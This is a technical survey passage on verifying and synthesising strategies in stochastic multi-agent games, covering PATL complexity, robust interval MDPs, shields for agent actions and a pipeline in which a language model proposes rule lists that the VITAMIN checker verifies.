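Belardinelli and colleagues explain the need for randomisation with a security example. Ann guards two zones of a forest and Bob guards two others. Each can cover one zone at a time, and Carol picks a zone to attack. If the guards use fixed choices that depend only on the current situation, Carol can learn them and attack an uncovered zone whenever the situation repeats. If each guard instead tosses a fair coin to choose a zone, Carol's target is uncovered with probability one half. Some goals don't need randomness. For example, the guards can ensure that at least one of each guard's zones survives by staying where they are.

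### How hard the problem is

Belardinelli and colleagues proved how the computational complexity of checking a formula depends on the logic and on whether the coalition may randomise. PATL* is more expressive than PATL because it allows combinations of temporal operators, such as "infinitely often", under one strategic operator.

| Logic | Coalition makes fixed choices | Coalition may randomise |
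|---|---|---|
| PATL | Δ₂ᵖ-complete | In EXPTIME, Δ₂ᵖ-hard |
| PATL* | PSPACE-complete | Open |

Δ₂ᵖ contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it may call a solver for NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the input, and EXPTIME contains those solvable in exponential time. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it is also in the class.

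*Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2023) gives the result for PATL with fixed choices. The algorithm guesses a strategy for the coalition and removes the actions that strategy doesn't use. The remaining agents then act as a single player in an ordinary decision process, which a PCTL checker can handle. An agent that can distinguish 20 situations, with two actions in each, has about a million fixed-choice strategies, so the number of guesses is large but finite.

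A coalition that may randomise has infinitely many strategies, so this approach fails. The 2024 paper instead treats the probabilities as unknown numbers. For the win-or-lose game, let r be the probability that Column plays Right and t the probability that Row plays Top. Column can guarantee 0.5 if there is an r between 0 and 1 such that, for every t between 0 and 1,

rt + (1 − r)(1 − t) ≥ 0.5

Setting r to 1/2 makes the left side 0.5 for every t. Existing algorithms can decide statements of this kind about real numbers, and the team used the algorithms' known running time to prove the EXPTIME bound. Once the coalition's strategy is fixed, the opponents can always reply optimally without memory or randomisation, so the formula needs only one unknown for each of their actions in each state.

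These theorems are about worst cases, and neither paper reports running the algorithms. Some small games may be quick to solve despite an exponential bound, but the bound gives no reason to expect that solving large ones is feasible.

### Why memory can make the problem unsolvable

Restricting a coalition to memoryless strategies can lower the probability of winning that it can guarantee. Suppose Row and Column play two rounds, a single coin toss fixes the order of Row's options for both rounds, and Row always takes the first-listed action. Column can't see the order, but it sees what Row played in the first round. Column wins the second round with certainty if it remembers that action, but only with probability 0.5 if it has no memory.

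If agents remember everything they have observed, which is called perfect recall, but don't see the whole state, no algorithm can evaluate every ATL formula correctly. Dima and Tiplea (2011) proved this in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*. The result holds even without probabilities.

The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple models of a computer with an unlimited tape. Dima and Tiplea translate a machine into a game and a formula that is true exactly when the machine never halts. A program that could check all such formulas could therefore decide whether any given Turing machine halts, which no algorithm can do.

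A game with finitely many states can represent an unlimited tape because, roughly speaking, the coalition's strategy stores the tape. With perfect recall, a strategy can prescribe a different action after each of infinitely many histories, so it can store an unlimited amount. The contents stay consistent because each agent has a limited view and must act the same way after histories that look the same to it. Its action after one history therefore restricts its actions after others, and a chain of such restrictions can force the strategy to imitate the machine step by step.

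The problem doesn't arise if agents see the whole state, because remembering the past doesn't help them achieve any goal that ATL can express. When moves are random and the player sees only part of the state, even a single-player game can be undecidable, as Belardinelli and colleagues note for PATL*. The player has to act on its beliefs about the hidden state, and there may be infinitely many possible beliefs.

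The problem is solvable in some restricted cases. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, prove this for games with hierarchical observation, where the players can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. A supervising program that reads everything an agent reads, plus its own logs, would fit this pattern, but two companies' agents with separate private data would not. Because ATL* has no probabilities, the result doesn't establish whether the problem is solvable for an agent that behaves randomly.

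### Long transcripts and memoryless strategies

A language model reads its transcript at every step, so a memoryless strategy, which looks only at the current state, describes it badly. Such a strategy can't represent "retry once, then ask a person" with the records agent's four states.

Belardinelli and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory can store that memory in its local state. For the two-round game, adding Row's last choice to the state is enough. In principle this works for any language model, because its context window (the amount of text it can process at once) is finite. But the EXPTIME bound is exponential in the number of states, and a model has far too many possible contexts to make each one a state, so the engineer again needs an abstraction.

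The restriction matters less when the language model is the opponent. The definition allows opponents any strategy, so a guarantee for Column holds even if Row uses its whole transcript. It would also hold if Row had read Column's program, as long as Row couldn't see the outcome of Column's next coin toss.

When the language model belongs to the coalition, a positive answer is still useful, because an agent with memory can also follow a memoryless strategy. The engineer can put that strategy into a program instead of relying on the model to follow it. A negative answer is weaker because it rules out only memoryless strategies, and an agent that reads its transcript might still meet the bound.

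A fixed description of the opponent can also miss patterns over time. Suppose Row plays Top half the time overall but switches actions in 90 percent of rounds, much like the alternating models in Foster's repeated task. In a formal model that contains only the overall frequency, Column wins with probability 0.5. If the state also records Row's last choice, Column can predict a switch and win 90 percent of later rounds.

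### Choosing a prompt instead of an action

In the games so far, each player chooses an action directly. A company that plays through a language model instead chooses a prompt, and the model's reply determines the action. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) proposes a framework for this situation. Each player has a set of possible prompts, some information about the game, and a fixed language model. The chosen prompt, the information and the model together determine the probability of each action.

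Zhu defines a reasoning equilibrium as a pair of prompts where neither player gains by changing only its own. Such an equilibrium may not exist if each player has to pick a single prompt. But if both players have finitely many prompts and may choose among them at random, an equilibrium always exists. This follows from Nash's existence result, because each pair of prompts has a definite average payoff, which makes choosing prompts an ordinary finite game.

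Zhu also proves that, against an opponent with a fixed strategy, a player who chooses the best prompt never gets a higher payoff than one who chooses the best distribution over actions. This is because every prompt produces some distribution, but the available prompts may not produce every distribution. The theorem doesn't extend to opponents who react. Zhu notes that a larger set of prompts can leave a player worse off if the opponent adapts to it.

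The paper's example is rock-paper-scissors with two prompts per player. A prompt to exploit the opponent's habits makes player A choose Rock, Paper and Scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and a prompt to counter the last move makes player D choose them with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Each player's other prompt makes all three moves equally likely. Zhu attributes these distributions to "a chosen LLM" but doesn't name the model or describe any test, so they are best read as assumptions.

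The printed payoffs are also wrong. The stated distributions give a payoff of exactly 0 for all four pairs of prompts, so all four are equilibria, because switching prompts never changes the payoff. Zhu instead reports that A earns about 0.075 per round when A tries to exploit habits and D counters the last move, and calls this pair an equilibrium. If that figure were right, the pair would not be an equilibrium, because D could avoid the loss by switching to the even mix, which the paper says brings the payoff to zero. The example still supports the claim that play in a reasoning equilibrium can differ from the usual equilibrium of one third each.

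A reasoning equilibrium protects a player only against the prompts in the opponent's set. An opponent not limited to those prompts could always play Scissors against A's mix, winning 60 percent of rounds and losing 20 percent, for an average gain of 0.4 per round.

To work out what a player can guarantee against such an opponent, the engineer can treat each prompt as an action in a stochastic game and include the model's reply in the probabilities of the next state. Suppose Column plays the win-or-lose game through a language model and has two prompts, one that makes the model play Right with probability 0.9 and another that makes it play Right with probability 0.6. By choosing between them at random, Column can set the probability of Right anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. The safest choice is 0.6, which guarantees a win with probability 0.4. If Column also had a prompt that makes the model always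 play Left, using it one time in six and the 0.6 prompt otherwise would restore the guarantee of 0.5.

The program must make this random choice itself, because language models rarely follow a stated probability. The guarantee also depends on the measured effect of each prompt. If a model update raised the 0.6 to 0.7, the same mix of prompts would play Right with probability 0.58, and the guarantee would fall to 0.42.

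## Finding strategies that tolerate wrong probability estimates

A model update can change how often a prompt produces an action, so a guarantee computed from the old frequency may no longer hold. To prepare for this, an engineer can give each uncertain probability a range and look for a strategy that works for every value in those ranges. This is only slightly harder than working with exact probabilities when there is a single goal. But if a requirement nests one probability bound inside another, no algorithm can always decide whether a suitable strategy exists, even if every probability is exact.

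### Computing the best strategy for one goal

Value iteration finds the highest probability of reaching a goal in a Markov decision process. It gives the goal the value 1 and every other state the value 0, and then repeatedly updates each state s other than the goal:

V(s) ← max over actions a of Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability of moving to s′ after action a. After n passes, V(s) is the highest probability of reaching the goal within n steps. The table shows the passes for the records agent with *done* as the goal.

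| Pass | Working | Error, if it retries | Error, if it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.796 | 0.95 |

Later passes change nothing, so the best strategy is to ask a person, and the agent then finishes with probability 0.995.

Kwiatkowska and Parker warn that extracting a strategy takes more care for maximum probabilities than for minimum ones. Suppose the agent can also wait in *error*, which leaves it in the same state. Waiting also has the value 0.95, because the agent could still ask later. A program that picks any action with the highest value might therefore make the agent wait forever. To avoid this, the program can store an action for each state while computing the values, and replace it only when another action is strictly better. Asking reaches 0.95 before waiting does, so the program keeps asking as the stored action.

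### When each probability has a range

Suppose a company can delegate a job to a language model, which succeeds with an estimated probability of 0.95, or use a fixed procedure that succeeds with probability 0.88. Ordinary synthesis produces a strategy that delegates, because 0.95 is higher. But the company has tested the model only a few times, and the true probability could be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.99. Robust synthesis uses the lowest value in that range, 0.80, and therefore selects the fixed procedure.

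This caution loses seven successes in every hundred jobs if the model's true rate is 0.95, and saves eight if the rate is 0.80. More testing can show whether the caution is needed. If the estimate stays at 0.95, raising the lower bound to 0.88 with 95 percent confidence takes 377 runs by Hoeffding's formula, or about 83 by the Wilson interval, which is approximate but narrower here.

The choice also depends on what can happen after a failure. If the company notices every failure and can still run the fixed procedure afterwards, delegating first succeeds with probability at least 0.80 + 0.20 · 0.88 = 0.976. The robust strategy is then to delegate first, even with the wide range.

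A decision process with such ranges is an interval MDP. Value iteration needs one change, a minimum over all distributions p that the ranges allow:

V(s) ← max over a of min over p of Σ p(s′) · V(s′)

The probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't all take their worst values at once. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) uses a greedy method to find the minimum. The method gives each next state its lower bound, then adds the remaining probability to the worst states first.

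For example, suppose an action leads to *done* with probability 0.7 to 0.9, to *error* with 0.1 to 0.3, and to *damage* with 0.01 to 0.1. The current values of these states are 1, 0.95 and 0. The lower bounds add up to 0.81, which leaves 0.19. Adding 0.09 to *damage* brings it to its upper bound, and the other 0.10 goes to *error*. The action's worst value is therefore 0.7 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.95 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.89.

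All the ranges have to be right at the same time, so the analyst has to divide the permitted 5 percent chance of error among them. If a model has 20 estimated probabilities, each one needs 683 runs instead of 377.

### Errors that move together

Intervals let every probability take its worst value independently, which can be too pessimistic if the errors have a common cause. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also allows probabilities that depend on shared unknown parameters.

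In one example, two companies use a river, and each decides at every step whether to treat its wastewater. Water quality is low, normal or high. If only one company treats its water, normal quality rises to high with probability 0.5 + x and falls to low otherwise, while high quality stays high with probability 0.75 − x. The unknown x lies between 0 and 0.25.

Starting from normal quality, a company that always treats its water can ensure high quality after two steps with probability at least (0.5 + x)(0.75 − x), whatever the other company does. This product is smallest at x = 0 and x = 0.25, where it equals 0.375, the figure the paper gives. If the two errors were not linked, each probability could vary independently between 0.5 and 0.75, and the guarantee would be only 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25.

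Berthon and colleagues also study a simpler model, called an ε-perturbation, in which every probability may differ from its estimate by up to ε. With x = 0, one company can ensure that water quality rises from normal to high in the next step with probability 0.5. With ε = 0.05, it can guarantee only a probability of 0.45. If both companies treat their water, the rise is certain in the original model and has probability at least 0.95 in the perturbed one.

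This definition also applies to probabilities of zero, so it can allow moves that the original model rules out. For the records agent with ε = 0.05, a finished job could move from *done* to *damage* with probability 0.05 at every later step, so damage would eventually be certain in the worst case. An engineer has to exempt moves that the program makes impossible.

He and Parker instead require the analyst to decide in advance which moves are possible. Those moves get a positive lower bound on their probability, and the others stay at zero. This avoids the problem with *done*, but the guarantee doesn't cover moves the analyst wrongly thought impossible. For a language-model agent, zero is safe if the surrounding program blocks the move, but not if the move is merely absent from the recorded runs.

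### Strategies with a small memory

Berthon and colleagues look for strategies that a coalition can carry out with limited memory and a partial view of the state. They represent each strategy as an automaton with a fixed number of modes. The automaton's next action depends on its current mode and observation, and each observation can change the mode. For example, the strategy "retry once, then ask a person" needs two modes, one before the first error and one after it.

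An automaton can do things that a strategy based on only the last k observations can't. Suppose a customer states at the start of a job whether the agent may delete old records, and the agent has to act on the answer after an unknown number of steps. An automaton with two modes can store the answer for any length of time, but an agent that remembers only the last k observations forgets it if the wait is long enough. Berthon and colleagues prove the general result with a similar example, in which a player has to match a colour it saw earlier.

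The requirements are formulas of PATL, the logic of what a coalition can guarantee. The formal definition requires a formula to be true for every allowed set of probabilities, which would let the coalition use a different strategy for each set. But an engineer has to choose a strategy before knowing the true probabilities, and so needs one that works for every set. For example, if one of two backups is corrupt and nobody knows which, there is always a backup that would restore the data, but neither choice works in both cases. The proofs fix a strategy first and then check it against every allowed set of probabilities, which is more useful.

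For ε-perturbations and a formula without nested coalitions, the algorithm guesses an automaton that fixes the coalition's choices. The other agents and the uncertain probabilities can then be treated as one opponent in an interval MDP, and the algorithm computes the worst result in polynomial time. For nested formulas, it also guesses which inner coalition formulas hold and verifies these guesses.

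The table shows the upper bounds on complexity. The middle column is for checking one reachability goal against every strategy, without a coalition.

| Uncertain probabilities | One goal, all strategies | PATL, bounded memory |
|---|---|---|
| Each off by at most ε | P | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Fixed number of parameters | NP ∩ co-NP | Σ₂ᵖ |
| Any number of parameters | ∀ℝ | Σ₃ᴿ |

P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, and co-NP contains those whose "no" answers are quick to check. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with the help of a solver for NP. ∀ℝ contains the problems that amount to checking whether a condition holds for all real values of its variables. Σ₃ᴿ contains those that amount to checking whether there are real numbers such that, for all others, there are further ones that satisfy a condition. The two Σ₂ᵖ results apply to coalitions that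 make fixed choices, while the Σ₃ᴿ result applies to coalitions that can randomise.

Every problem in the table is decidable, whereas PATL with a partial view and unlimited memory is not. Tolerating small errors adds little theoretical complexity. With exact probabilities and fixed memoryless choices, the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, and Δ₂ᵖ is contained in Σ₂ᵖ.

However, Berthon and colleagues don't prove matching lower bounds for the robust PATL problems, so these may be easier than the table suggests. They also report no implementation and leave open how to compute the largest error a given strategy can tolerate. This is easy to compute in the delegation example, where delegating remains the better choice unless the model's success rate is more than 0.07 below its estimate.

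### Games with uncertain moves

He and Parker have implemented robust synthesis for two players, or two coalitions, that see the whole state and act at the same time. Their method adds an imaginary player, called nature, that picks probabilities within the intervals. If the players have opposite goals, nature sides with the opponent. At each state, the program finds the worst probabilities for every pair of actions, then solves the resulting one-round game by linear programming.

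Suppose that in the win-or-lose version of matching pennies, a referee sometimes fails to record Column's win. Top with Right counts as a win for Column with probability 0.7 to 0.9, and Bottom with Left with probability 0.9 to 1. The worst case for Column is 0.7 and 0.9. To guard against it, Column should play Right with probability 0.5625, which guarantees a win with probability 0.394. If Column instead used the midpoints of the two ranges, it would play Right with probability 0.543 and calculate a guarantee of 0.434, but the worst case would reduce this to 0.380.

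He and Parker added their method to PRISM-games and tested it on existing models of robots, radio jamming and network protocols, usually allowing errors of up to 0.01 in the probabilities. When players had opposed goals, robust verification took at most about twice as long as ordinary verification, and it handled models with more than two million states within two hours. On the largest model of the Aloha network protocol, robust verification was faster, taking 4,261 seconds instead of 4,670, because the values settled after fewer passes.

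Equilibria between players with different goals were much harder to compute. In a game with 20,450 states, two robots each try to reach a target within 12 steps without crashing. The ordinary calculation took 9 seconds and the robust one took 48 minutes. The sum of the two robots' success probabilities fell from 0.49 to 0.40, although no probability estimate was off by more than 0.01. Small errors can add up over a run, so an engineer can't judge their effect from the width of the intervals alone.

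A robust equilibrium must also remain an equilibrium for every probability within the intervals. One may not exist, even if each game with exact probabilities has an equilibrium.

### Learning the probabilities by playing

The intervals have to come from data. *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) presents an algorithm for collecting it. The algorithm plays the game repeatedly, estimates the probabilities of the moves, and steers new runs towards actions it has rarely tried. It stops when any remaining error in the probabilities can change a player's result only slightly.

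With a chosen confidence, the algorithm then either returns an approximate equilibrium or reports that no exact equilibrium in memoryless strategies exists. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, and the total payoff is within ε of that of the best exact equilibrium, if there is one. In a game built to have no exact equilibrium in memoryless strategies, the algorithm correctly reported this in all ten runs. In another game without one, it returned an approximate equilibrium, which the guarantee allows.

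Up to logarithmic factors, the number of runs is at most proportional to

R² · H⁴ · |S|² · |A| / (p · ε²)

where R is the largest reward per step, H the number of steps, |S| the number of states and |A| the number of joint actions. The last quantity, p, is the guaranteed chance of reaching the action that is hardest to reach. Doubling the length of a run can therefore require 16 times as many runs. In the experiments, the growth with H was almost exactly this steep.

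The six test games were very small, but the algorithm needed millions of runs. A game with four states and a limit of three steps took 5.9 million, even with an allowed error of 0.2. It took so many because the algorithm stops only when ½RH² times the largest estimation error for any action is at most ε/4. An action's estimation error is the sum of the errors in its probabilities. With R = 1, H = 3 and ε = 0.2, this sum must be at most 0.011 for every action. If each run needed only one language-model call, at the 7.3 seconds per call measured in the segregation simulation, 5.9 million runs would take about 500 days.

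Steering the runs reduces the number needed. In a game with hard-to-reach rewards, the algorithm needed 43 million runs, while choosing actions at random took 730 million.

The algorithm also assumes that it controls both players during learning and knows in advance which moves are possible, which limits its use against an opponent. It could suit a company that tests two of its own agents in a simulator, but an attacker won't try out rare actions on request. The delegation example needs only hundreds of runs because it has a single unknown probability and one decision.

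### Shields: blocking actions that are too risky

A strategy prescribes what the agent does, whereas a shield only removes actions whose risk is above a limit and lets the language model choose among the rest. The engineer computes the risk of an action by assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

Suppose the records agent has a risk limit of 0.1 in the *error* state. Asking a person leads to damage with probability 0.05, so the shield allows it. Retrying leads to damage with probability at least 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.005 = 0.204, even if the agent asks at every later error, so the shield blocks it. The agent can then only ask, and the probability of damage from the start is 0.005, whichever action the language model would have chosen.

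The result doesn't depend on how the model makes its choices, but depends on the other probabilities. If these are given as ranges, the shield should use the worst values in them. For example, if the risk of asking lies between 0.03 and 0.12, the shield uses 0.12 and blocks both actions. The engineer then has to specify what happens next, such as stopping the job or taking the less risky action.

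A limit on each decision doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. With a limit of 0.21, the shield allows every retry, because each has a risk of 0.204 if the agent asks from then on. But an agent that always retries has a total risk of 0.217. The total can exceed the limit by much more. Suppose an agent can stop safely at any time, or make another edit that corrupts the record with probability 0.09. A shield with a limit of 0.1 allows every edit, yet ten edits corrupt the record with probability 1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61. To limit the total risk, the program has to keep track of how much risk the agent has already taken.

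ProbGuard's household tests are close to a test of a shield on a language-model agent. However, ProbGuard judges the current state from the agent's recorded behaviour, while a shield compares the available actions by assuming that the safest continuation follows each one. A shield can also remove a blocked action from the list before the model receives the list, which avoids refusals. Agent-C avoids refusals in a similar way, but it enforces fixed rules and doesn't compute risks.

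### Why a whole formula is harder

Shields and value iteration deal with one goal at a time. Suppose the owner of the records agent has two requirements: damage in at most 1.5 percent of jobs, and a question to a person in at most 5 percent. In PCTL, with the label *asked* for jobs in which the agent has asked someone, they are

P≤0.015[F damage] ∧ P≤0.05[F asked]

Always asking satisfies only the damage limit, and always retrying satisfies only the limit on questions. An agent that retries with a fixed probability r at every error meets both limits if r is between about 0.52 and 0.62. The owner therefore needs a random choice, which the program should make itself. If the damage limit were 1.3 percent, no strategy would meet both limits, because the lowest possible damage with questions in 5 percent of jobs is 1.34 percent.

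Model checking avoids this problem by treating the parts of the formula separately. If "and" is replaced with "or", every strategy meets the requirement, since an agent that asks in more than 5 percent of jobs causes damage in less than 1.34 percent. But a PCTL checker reports that the whole formula is false, because it tests each part against the worst strategy for that part. Always retrying breaks the damage limit, and always asking breaks the limit on questions. This result is correct under PCTL's usual definition, in which each P operator covers all strategies separately. In synthesis, one strategy has to satisfy the whole formula.

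Kwiatkowska and Parker describe multi-objective methods that can find such a strategy for several goals side by side. Nested formulas are harder to handle, because an inner formula's truth can depend on the history. If the agent retries at the first error and asks at the second, its chance of finishing is 0.796 at the first error and 0.95 at the second, so P≥0.9[F done] is false on the first visit to *error* and true on the second. A checker would therefore have to mark each history, rather than each state, as satisfying the formula or not, and there are infinitely many histories.

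### Where synthesis becomes undecidable

Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2006) proved in *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* that no algorithm can decide, for every MDP and every PCTL formula, whether some history-dependent strategy satisfies the formula. This is true even though an MDP has no opponent, only one player and chance. It also holds for a small part of PCTL whose only temporal operators are "eventually" with probability exactly 5/8, exactly 1 or above 0, and "always" with probability 1.

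The problem has been called "highly undecidable". Even a machine that could decide whether any given program halts could not solve it.

Roughly speaking, a formula can force the strategy to simulate a computer with unlimited memory, as in the undecidability proof for ATL. Here the strategy stores numbers in its probabilities, for example n as 1/2ⁿ, and exact requirements on probabilities link one choice to another. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent to one of two places, from which it reaches the goal with probabilities x and y. If the overall probability must be 5/8, then x + y must be 5/4, so x determines y.

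Brázdil and colleagues note that these games are generally not determined when there is an opponent. The agent may have no strategy that satisfies the formula against every opponent, even when the opponent has no strategy that prevents every agent from satisfying it.

The problem becomes decidable again if the formula contains no intermediate probabilities. *Stochastic Games with Branching-Time Winning Objectives* shows this for formulas limited to "eventually" with probability 1 or above 0 and "always" with probability 1. Deciding whether a strategy exists is then EXPTIME-complete, and finite memory is enough. Such formulas can require that an agent finishes with probability 1, but they can't limit the probability of damage to 1 percent.

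Adding "always" with probability above 0 can already make infinite memory necessary. Suppose an agent can keep working or finish, and consider this requirement:

P>0[G(¬done ∧ P>0[F done])]

The requirement is that, with positive probability, the agent keeps working forever even though finishing is possible at every point. An agent with finite memory can't meet it, because such an agent behaves like a finite Markov chain and finishes with probability 1 if finishing is always possible. But an agent with infinite memory can meet it by making its chance of finishing fall quickly enough from step to step, as in the earlier example of a loop that may never end.

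Engineers who need numerical limits can instead restrict the strategy. If it has a fixed number of memory modes and makes no random choices, there are finitely many candidates. Each one turns the MDP into a Markov chain, on which a PCTL checker can evaluate the whole formula, including its nested parts. If the strategy may randomise, its probabilities are finitely many unknowns, and algorithms for real arithmetic can decide whether suitable values exist. Both problems are decidable, but solving them can be slow because the number of candidates or unknowns grows quickly with the size of the model.

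Kučera and Stražovský (2008), in *On the Controller Synthesis for Finite-State Markov Decision Processes*, gave an algorithm that finds a controller satisfying a PCTL requirement if one exists within a restricted class. The restriction is necessary because the general problem is undecidable. They also proved that an algorithm can decide whether some controller still meets the requirement when the probabilities differ slightly from their estimates.

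Checking a given strategy is much easier than finding one. If someone proposes a short list of rules for the records agent, the checker examines only one Markov chain, with intervals in place of exact probabilities if those are uncertain.

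## Letting a language model propose strategies that a checker must accept

Checking a strategy is much easier than finding one, so an engineer can have a language model propose strategies and a model checker test them. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) does this for games with several players. The language model's proposals are random and may be wrong, so the method keeps only those that pass the model checker's formal check.

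### Strategies as short lists of rules

The method looks for natural strategies, which Jamroga, Malvone and Murano introduced in 2019 to describe plans that people could follow. A natural strategy is an ordered list of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". The agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. The last rule's condition is always true, so the agent always has an action to take.

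The records agent could use this list:

1. If *error*, ask a person.
2. Otherwise, proceed.

In the *error* state, "proceed" means retry. The size of a list is the number of symbols in its conditions. This list has size 2, with one symbol for *error* and one for "true", the last rule's condition. The only list of size 1 is "always proceed", because the last rule's action must be available in every state and the agent can ask a person only after an error.

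The logic NatATL extends ATL with a limit on the size of strategies. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≤k ψ means that coalition A has natural strategies with a total size of at most k that make ψ true on every run, whatever the other players do. The game has no probabilities, so chance has to be modelled as another player, whose moves determine when errors occur and whether a retry works.

The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩≤2 F(done ∨ damage) is true for the records agent, because an agent that asks after an error always reaches the end of the job. The formula is false with a limit of 1, because the other player can cause a new error after every retry.

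Conditions can also refer to the past. A list for "retry once, then ask a person" needs a condition that is true when the job has already had one error and now has another. Aruta and colleagues used only memoryless lists, whose conditions refer to the current state alone.

### Why a complete search takes too long

Existing checkers for NatATL go through all lists up to the size limit. Suppose an agent has five actions and can observe ten facts, and each condition is a single fact. Each position then has 50 possible rules, except the last, which has five. This gives 250 lists of size 2, about 31 million of size 5 and about 10¹⁶ of size 10. Some of these lists have the same effect, but the number still grows exponentially with the limit. For a coalition, the search must also try every way of dividing the limit among the agents.

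For P facts, B logical connectives and A actions, Aruta and colleagues give an upper bound proportional to

(P + B)^(k²) · A^k

The k² allows for k rules with conditions of k symbols each. This is more than needed, because the conditions can have only k symbols in total, but a tighter count also grows exponentially.

By contrast, checking one memoryless list is quick, because the list fixes all the coalition's choices. The whole problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time for any fixed limit, though this can still take very long when there are many lists. If the limit is part of the input, the problem is Δ₂ᵖ-complete, like PATL with fixed memoryless choices.

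### From a proposal to an accepted strategy

The pipeline starts with a prompt that describes the game, the coalition, the size limit and the objective. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, reasons about the game and returns a list of rules for each agent in the coalition. A program rejects replies that have the wrong format, lack a final rule, or name an agent or action that doesn't exist.

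The model checker VITAMIN then checks that the lists are within the size limit, that their actions are available, and that they achieve the objective whatever the other players do. If it rejects them, the program turns VITAMIN's diagnosis into a message for the language model, which tries again. For the records agent with a limit of 2, the language model might first propose "always proceed". VITAMIN would find that the agent could loop forever, and the language model could then add the rule for errors. The published algorithm allows one new attempt after an unusable reply and one after a rejected list.

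VITAMIN also checks whether the coalition could win in ordinary ATL, which doesn't limit the size of a strategy. If it can't, no natural strategy exists either, and the pipeline can stop. If it can, a natural strategy may exist, but even the shortest one could exceed the size limit.

An older model, Qwen2.5-32B, often replied in the wrong format, with or without fine-tuning. The team refined the prompt on 200 instances over about six rounds. Describing the game in a compact text format instead of the original data format raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points.

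### The test games

The team built a collection of 4,211 instances, each with a game and a formula. Gemini 3.1 Pro suggested scenarios such as access control, traffic management and medical operations. Five experts removed the unsuitable ones and wrote the first games and formulas by hand, including some that the coalition can't win.

The team then generated variants, some with only new names and others with a different size limit or coalition, a redirected move, or an extra agent that interferes. When some outcomes were rare, the team added more variants of instances with those outcomes, using only changes that keep a winning strategy winning, such as renaming or raising the size limit.

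The team kept all variants of each original game in the same part of the data, so it didn't develop the prompt on near-copies of the test games. But the test set still contains groups of similar games, so it has fewer independent problems than games.

### What the 92 percent measures

The evaluation covers 1,411 instances. A result counts as correct if VITAMIN accepts the proposed strategy, or if the language model proposes none and the ATL check confirms that none exists. By this measure, 92 percent of the results are correct. This figure includes games with no winning strategy, so it isn't the share of winnable games that the language model solved.

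In 41 cases, VITAMIN rejected the final proposal. The paper calls these false positives, but the pipeline never presented these strategies as correct. In another 72 cases, the language model proposed no valid strategy although the ATL check had found that the coalition could win. Some of these 72 cases may not be errors, because every winning strategy may have exceeded the size limit.

The team excluded another 51 instances in which the reply was cut off at the 8,192-token limit. Counting them as failures would lower the accuracy to about 89 percent.

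The paper doesn't report the accuracy of another language model, or of a simple program that tries short lists first. Such a program would solve the records agent's game almost immediately, so it's unclear how much the language model contributes on the easier instances.

The only baseline is for running time. It is NatSTV, an existing tool that searches for natural strategies without a language model.

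| Tool | States | Agents in coalition | Size limit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatSTV | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0.8 s |
| NatSTV | 10 | 3 | 8 | 96 s |
| NatSTV | 12 | 3 | 10 | 313 s |
| NatSTV | 14 | 3 | 10 | timed out |
| Language model and VITAMIN | 6 | 2 | 3 | 70 s |
| Language model and VITAMIN | 10 | 2 | 5 | 80 s |
| Language model and VITAMIN | 20 | 5 | 10 | 120 s |
| Language model and VITAMIN | 50 | 11 | 100 | 200 s |

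NatSTV is much faster than the pipeline on the smallest games and much slower on larger ones. However, a complete search can also show that no strategy within the limit exists, which the pipeline can do only when the ATL check is negative. The limit of 100 in the last row is less impressive than it looks. Raising the limit lengthens a complete search but makes the language model's task easier, because a short list still meets it.

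The game's description has to fit into the prompt, which restricts the method to small and medium-sized games. Fifty states is far fewer than the two million that robust verification handled in PRISM-games, though PRISM-games doesn't limit the size of strategies.

### What acceptance guarantees

An accepted strategy achieves its objective in the given game as long as the game, the formula and VITAMIN itself are correct. The temperature, the seed and the wording of the prompt affect whether the language model finds a strategy, but not whether an accepted strategy works.

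VITAMIN's check covers every run of the game, so repeated proposals don't weaken the guarantee, unlike repeated attempts in statistical testing.

A failed search does not prove that no winning list exists. Suppose one exists and the language model finds it with probability 0.3 on each independent attempt. Three attempts all fail with probability 0.7³, or about 34 percent. This probability is higher if the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

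The guarantee is lost if the owner of the records agent puts the accepted rules into a prompt and lets a language model decide what to do, because the model may not follow them. The owner should instead write the rules into the program, which takes only a few lines. The program then decides whether to ask the person a question, and the language model can still write the question.

The program must also correctly recognise when a condition holds. If it relies on the language model to report errors, an unreported error makes the program follow the wrong rule, and the guarantee no longer applies.

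### Rule lists with probabilities

NatATL can't limit how often damage occurs. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, defined a probabilistic version, NatPATL, which combines natural strategies with the probability bounds of PATL. Its size limit applies to each agent separately. With the records agent's original probabilities, the formula

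⟨⟨agent⟩⟩≤2 P≤0.01[F damage]

is true, because the list that asks after every error has a damage probability of 0.005. With a size limit of 1 it is false, because the agent can only retry, which gives 0.0217.

A rule may also choose its action at random. For example, a list that retries after an error with probability 0.57 and otherwise asks a person would meet the owner's original limits on damage and on questions, given in the previous section.

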